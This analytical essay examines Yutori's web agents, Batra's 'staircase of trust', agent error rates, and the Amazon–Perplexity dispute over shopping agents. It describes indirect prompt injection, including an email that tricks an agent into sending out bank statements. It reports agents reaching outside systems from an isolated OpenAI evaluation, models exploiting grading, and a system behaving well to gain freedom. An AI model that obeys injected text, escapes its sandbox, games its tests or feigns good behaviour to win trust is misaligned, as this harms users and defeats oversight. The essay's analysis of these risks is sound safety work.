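Website owners have reasons to object to agents, which add to the load on their servers and don't look at advertisements. When Stack Overflow's interviewer raised the problem of load, Batra accepted that Yutori's agents contributed to it, but he distinguished them from bots that copy a site's content and give nothing back. He said that a person who sends an agent to a page would otherwise have gone there in person, and that the owner should think of the visitor as a buyer's agent for someone who seriously wants something. He suggested that the agent might pay for access in some cases, and that the website might pay to attract the agent in others.

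The comparison is closest when an agent runs a single errand. An agent that checks a page every hour for weeks, or one of hundreds running in parallel, makes visits that no person would have made. Payment by the website also creates a conflict of interest, since a buyer's agent who takes money from sellers has a reason to favour the ones who pay.

A lawsuit by Amazon has tested part of this answer. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for users and, like Navigator, works from screenshots. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025. It complained, among other things, that it had to filter out visits by AI before it could charge advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder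 to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

A district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, and a federal appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The law punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and in his view the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon tried again, and the court turned it down on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

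The ruling comes close to Batra's view that an agent's visit is a visit by the person who sent it. But it may not protect his company's products. Comet runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, which was important to the decision. The Navigators that Batra described working in parallel each run in a cloud browser, so the user's computer doesn't contact the shop. He also showed a version that works inside the user's Chrome browser, which is more like Comet. Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers agree to.

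Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and users who sent Muse to the store saw a message that unauthorised agents violated Amazon's conditions of use. The company cited security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. It also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

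Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. This is a serious answer to Batra's comparison, because a seller can refuse to deal with a buyer's agent even when the buyer is real. In 2025 Batra predicted that putting up walls would "play poorly" with companies' users. Amazon is a hard case for that prediction because it sells its own AI agents and is large enough that customers may give up the agent before they give up the store.

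The dispute also complicates Batra's view that popular sites were the most likely to welcome agents. A restaurant makes its money from meals and has little reason to turn away a diner's agent, while Amazon also earns money from advertisements, which agents ignore. Batra's approach may therefore meet less resistance on smaller sites than on the biggest ones. His idea that one side might pay the other is untested. The open questions in *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) include how money will change hands and whether shoppers want agents at all.

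## Mistakes, trust and risk when agents act for people

Once a website allows an agent, the user has to decide how much the agent may do there. An agent might waste a few minutes by misreading a menu or, more seriously, waste money by buying the wrong concert ticket. Batra advises starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm and letting agents do more as users come to trust them.

### How small errors become failed tasks

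In the CPO Club interview, Batra explained that web tasks are hard for agents because each click changes what the agent sees next. An early mistake can lead to more mistakes later. The agent may land on a frozen page, or one unrelated to the task, and then have to find its way back.

An agent's success on long tasks depends heavily on whether it can notice and repair its mistakes, as a simple calculation (not Batra's) shows. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that never repairs a mistake will complete a 40-step task about 67% of the time (0.99^40). If it repairs half of its mistakes, the figure rises to about 82%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 96%. Navigator's score of 97.3% on popular websites suggests that good agents either make mistakes on fewer than 1% of steps or repair most of them.

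Some mistakes can't be undone. Batra's example is a website form that doesn't let users go back after they click "submit", and many purchases are just as final. Suppose the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes on the first 39 of the 40 steps, but the last step is a purchase it can't cancel. Mistakes on that last step then cause about a fifth of all the failures.

Developers also need to know which step caused a failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Yutori has people label individual clicks as right or wrong, but Batra finds these labels noisy because there is often more than one good route. For example, one agent might type a query into the search box while another clicks a tab, and both reach the right page. Chatbot companies can show a user two answers and ask which is better, but that doesn't work for purchases because users don't want to buy the same ticket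 twice.

### Agents that run for months

Yutori's first product, Scouts, uses teams of agents to watch the web for something the user has described, such as a price cut, and email the user when they find it. Some Scouts run for months. Batra said they can slowly drift away from the original request, and that developers had no experience of rewarding agents for success or failure over such long periods.

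One of his own Scouts shows how this happens. He told Stack Overflow that he had asked the Scout for news about a deal in which Meta hired a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The Scout found that Meta had created a new laboratory after the deal, so it began to follow the laboratory. Within ten weeks, it had gone on to report on the people the laboratory hired, the companies they had left, and finally the recruits who were already quitting.

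Batra told the story to show how interesting long-running agents can be, and he may well have wanted all of that news. Another user might have wanted only the deal. The agent can't tell the two apart without feedback, so Yutori relies on users to give it. According to Yutori's *What's New* (2026), since November 2025 users have been able to correct a Scout by replying to its emails, and since February 2026 they have also been able to read and edit the guidelines that the software derives from their comments.

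Users can correct a Scout through feedback when they can see that it has drifted. If it drifts to a neighbouring topic, it sends emails slightly off the subject, and the user can complain. But if it stops looking for something, it sends nothing, and the user may assume there is no news.

### The staircase of trust

Batra's main remedy for serious mistakes is to climb what he calls the "staircase of trust". The first step is a read-only agent, which gathers information but doesn't buy, book, send or change anything. Scouts began this way in June 2025. It didn't log in to websites or ask for card details, and if it made a mistake it could try again. Batra's co-founder Abhishek Das told Goldman that his Scout emailed him when a tennis court in a San Francisco park became free on Mondays at 7:30 a.m., and he then booked it himself.

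Batra expects users who find this helpful to want more. Someone following a band will want a ticket, and a recruiter following a candidate will want a draft email. He thinks a company should ask for logins and payment details only at that point. He criticises apps that ask for access to a user's calendar and inbox before showing what they can do. In his view, that approach might make an app go viral but gives people little reason to trust it.

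The staircase limits the damage an agent can do while its makers are still finding its faults. But if performance on a task depends on training for that task, as Batra holds, a good record of finding tickets is limited evidence that an agent can buy them. A user also sees only a small sample of an agent's work. An agent that fails at 3% of tasks has a better than one in five chance of completing 50 in a row, and someone who has watched it do so could easily conclude that it doesn't fail.

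A company can avoid this by setting an agent's freedom independently of its record. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels of autonomy and argues that developers can choose an agent's level deliberately and separately from its capability. A developer who took this view could make an agent ask before every large payment, however many it had already made correctly. On Batra's staircase, satisfied users push the company to let the agent do more.

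### Practising on copies and checking the result

Batra's second remedy is to let agents practise risky actions on replica websites, as his robots did in simulated buildings, so that a mistaken purchase costs nothing.

In Yutori's work on Navigator n2, some replica applications had bugs or loopholes that the company had to fix. A replica may also lack quirks of the real site, such as a pop-up window or a payment page that times out.

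Yutori therefore also trains on real websites, and its *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026) presents reinforcement learning on live sites as one of the model's distinctive features. The notes to Batra's Chain of Thought episode describe a way to check an agent's work on a live site without copying the site. A page's URL often records choices such as dates and filters, so a program can read it to see whether the agent chose correctly. This method suits searches, which change nothing on the site, but is less useful for purchases, for which Batra said replicas were necessary.

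Practice in a copy protects the outside world only if the agent can't leave the copy. In July 2026, agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluation reached outside systems, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Batra recommends copies to make accidents harmless, but he didn't discuss agents that break out of them.

His third remedy is to judge an agent by its finished work. He argues that checking a result is usually easier than producing it, a difference researchers call the generator-verifier gap. Finding a restaurant table for 6:30 p.m. may take dozens of clicks, but a person can confirm that the agent found one by looking at a single screenshot.

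A screenshot is better evidence that a table is free than that none is. If the agent reports that none is free, the screenshot shows only the page it looked at, and the agent may have missed a second page or another branch of the restaurant. Checking is also harder for software than for people. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call verification "a critical challenge" in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* and warn that without a reliable way to do it, developers can trust neither their test scores nor their training. For example, the human and automatic grades for the first Navigator differed by 14 points.

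A check after a purchase can reveal that an agent bought the wrong ticket, but by then the money may be gone. To prevent the mistake, someone has to check the order before the agent places it.

### From Scouts to Delegate

Yutori has moved quickly up Batra's staircase. On 1 April 2026, less than ten months after Scouts launched, the company announced that its agents could log in to websites and "book, buy, reserve, reply". On 23 April it launched Delegate, an agent that works across a user's email, calendar, messaging apps and the web. Yutori had already listed completing purchases among Navigator's abilities when it opened that agent to developers in November 2025.

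Delegate lets users choose how much freedom to give it. They can tell it to plan but take no action without permission, allow a limited set of actions, or allow a wider range, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026). A window shows the pages it visits and the buttons it clicks, during the task and afterwards. Passwords stay on the user's computer, in an app called Yutori Local.

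Yutori's *Letting your team delegate to AI*, a briefing for companies whose staff want to use Delegate, describes further safeguards. Delegate logs each action with the time and the app. Its access to connected accounts is read-only by default, and users can revoke it. In proactive mode, Delegate acts on its own when an action is "low-risk and confident", and otherwise prepares a draft and asks.

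This last rule directly addresses irreversible mistakes because it puts the check before the action. But it depends on the agent correctly judging which actions are risky and how sure it should be. The briefing doesn't define "low-risk". An email that looks routine to software may still damage a friendship or a business deal, and an agent with jagged capabilities may be confident about the things it gets wrong.

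In Yutori's advertising, *Why cowork when you can delegate?* promises that Delegate will finish work from one prompt, and also that it "always asks before acting on anything sensitive". These promises are in tension, because more questions make the agent safer but leave the user with more to do. People who have to approve dozens of routine actions may also stop reading the requests.

The briefing describes staff connecting their email, calendar and customer records. In 2025 Batra had asked whether anyone would want to hand over a work inbox without knowing what an agent could deliver. Delegate may still follow his rule in practice. In a demonstration that SiliconANGLE described, his co-founder Devi Parikh gave it a long list of chores, and it separated those it could start at once from those that needed more access. But a company that connects every account on the first day gives the agent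 broad access before learning what it can deliver.

Yutori also cites outside security audits. It reports SOC 2 Type II certification in its April announcement, but Type I in its briefing and on its product page. A Type I audit examines the design of a company's controls at one moment, and a Type II audit also tests how well they work over several months, but neither measures how often an agent buys the wrong thing.

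### Hostile text on web pages

The mistakes Batra described to CPO Club and Stack Overflow are accidents, in which an agent misreads a page or clicks the wrong button. An attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately through indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that an agent is likely to read. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this the primary new threat to all browsers with agents. The text can be on a malicious site, or in an advertisement or customer review on a legitimate one.

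OpenAI gives the example of a user who lets an agent work through their email. An attacker sends a message that tricks the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them back. OpenAI considers defending against such attacks a challenge for the whole industry and expects attackers to keep developing new ones.

Calculations that assume a fixed error rate don't apply to attacks, because an attacker can look for a page or wording that makes the agent fail and then use it repeatedly. Agents also read a lot of text that no person sees. An average Scout run in December 2025 used 76 agents and processed about a million tokens.

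Batra's first step, the read-only agent without logins, is a good defence against hostile text, though he proposed it for a different reason. Hostile text can still make such an agent send a false report, but the agent has no bank statements to give away and no card to charge. OpenAI makes a similar argument with the example of a customer support worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the employer has to limit what the worker can give away.

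Safeguards protect less as the agent is allowed to do more. Keeping passwords on the user's computer stops an attacker from stealing them, but an agent that is already logged in can do harm without revealing any password. Read-only access to an inbox prevents the agent from deleting or sending email there, but if it can fill in forms on other websites, it could still pass on what it has read.

Batra's other remedies help less. Developers can put hostile text in replicas and train agents to ignore it, but attackers will write new text. Checking the result may confirm that the agent booked the right table but miss that it also copied a private document. Asking the user before a sensitive action is more useful, but the agent must recognise the action as sensitive and describe it accurately, and an agent misled by an attacker's message may do neither.

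### Batra's record on catastrophic risk and regulation

In the CPO Club and Stack Overflow interviews, Batra gave no view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, on calls to pause its development, or on laws to control it. When Stack Overflow's host joked about "accidental terminators", Batra agreed that nobody wants those, then explained why simulation is a good source of training data. He mentioned regulation once, as one of several things that might force large companies to change their businesses.

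In 2017, news reports claimed that a Facebook chatbot had invented its own language. Batra, who was working at the company, defended that one experiment. He called the sensational coverage irresponsible and wrote that nothing alarming was happening in the research, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017). The notes to his May 2023 interview with TWIML AI list "caution on the responsible use" of language models as a topic but do not record what he said about it.

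He may have said more elsewhere, for example on social media. Neither his years at Meta nor his silence in interviews about a product shows what his opinion is.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

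Batra's view that AGI is far off is consistent with this, because he was using a definition that includes physical skills. An AI system could do great harm through computers long before any robot can run a household.

The work of Batra's company, Yutori, is more relevant to the problem of gaming. Yutori looks for loopholes in its practice tests, and these are a small version of what worries Christiano. The search can find only the tricks that the testing agents happen to reveal, and Yutori uses it to build a better office assistant.

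The staircase of trust would be a weak defence against the kind of takeover Christiano fears. People give an agent larger jobs after it behaves well on small ones, which makes sense if its failures are honest mistakes that show up early. But a system that behaved well to gain more freedom would pass every step. Batra proposed the staircase for agents that book tables and buy tickets, and he has not offered it as a defence against takeover.
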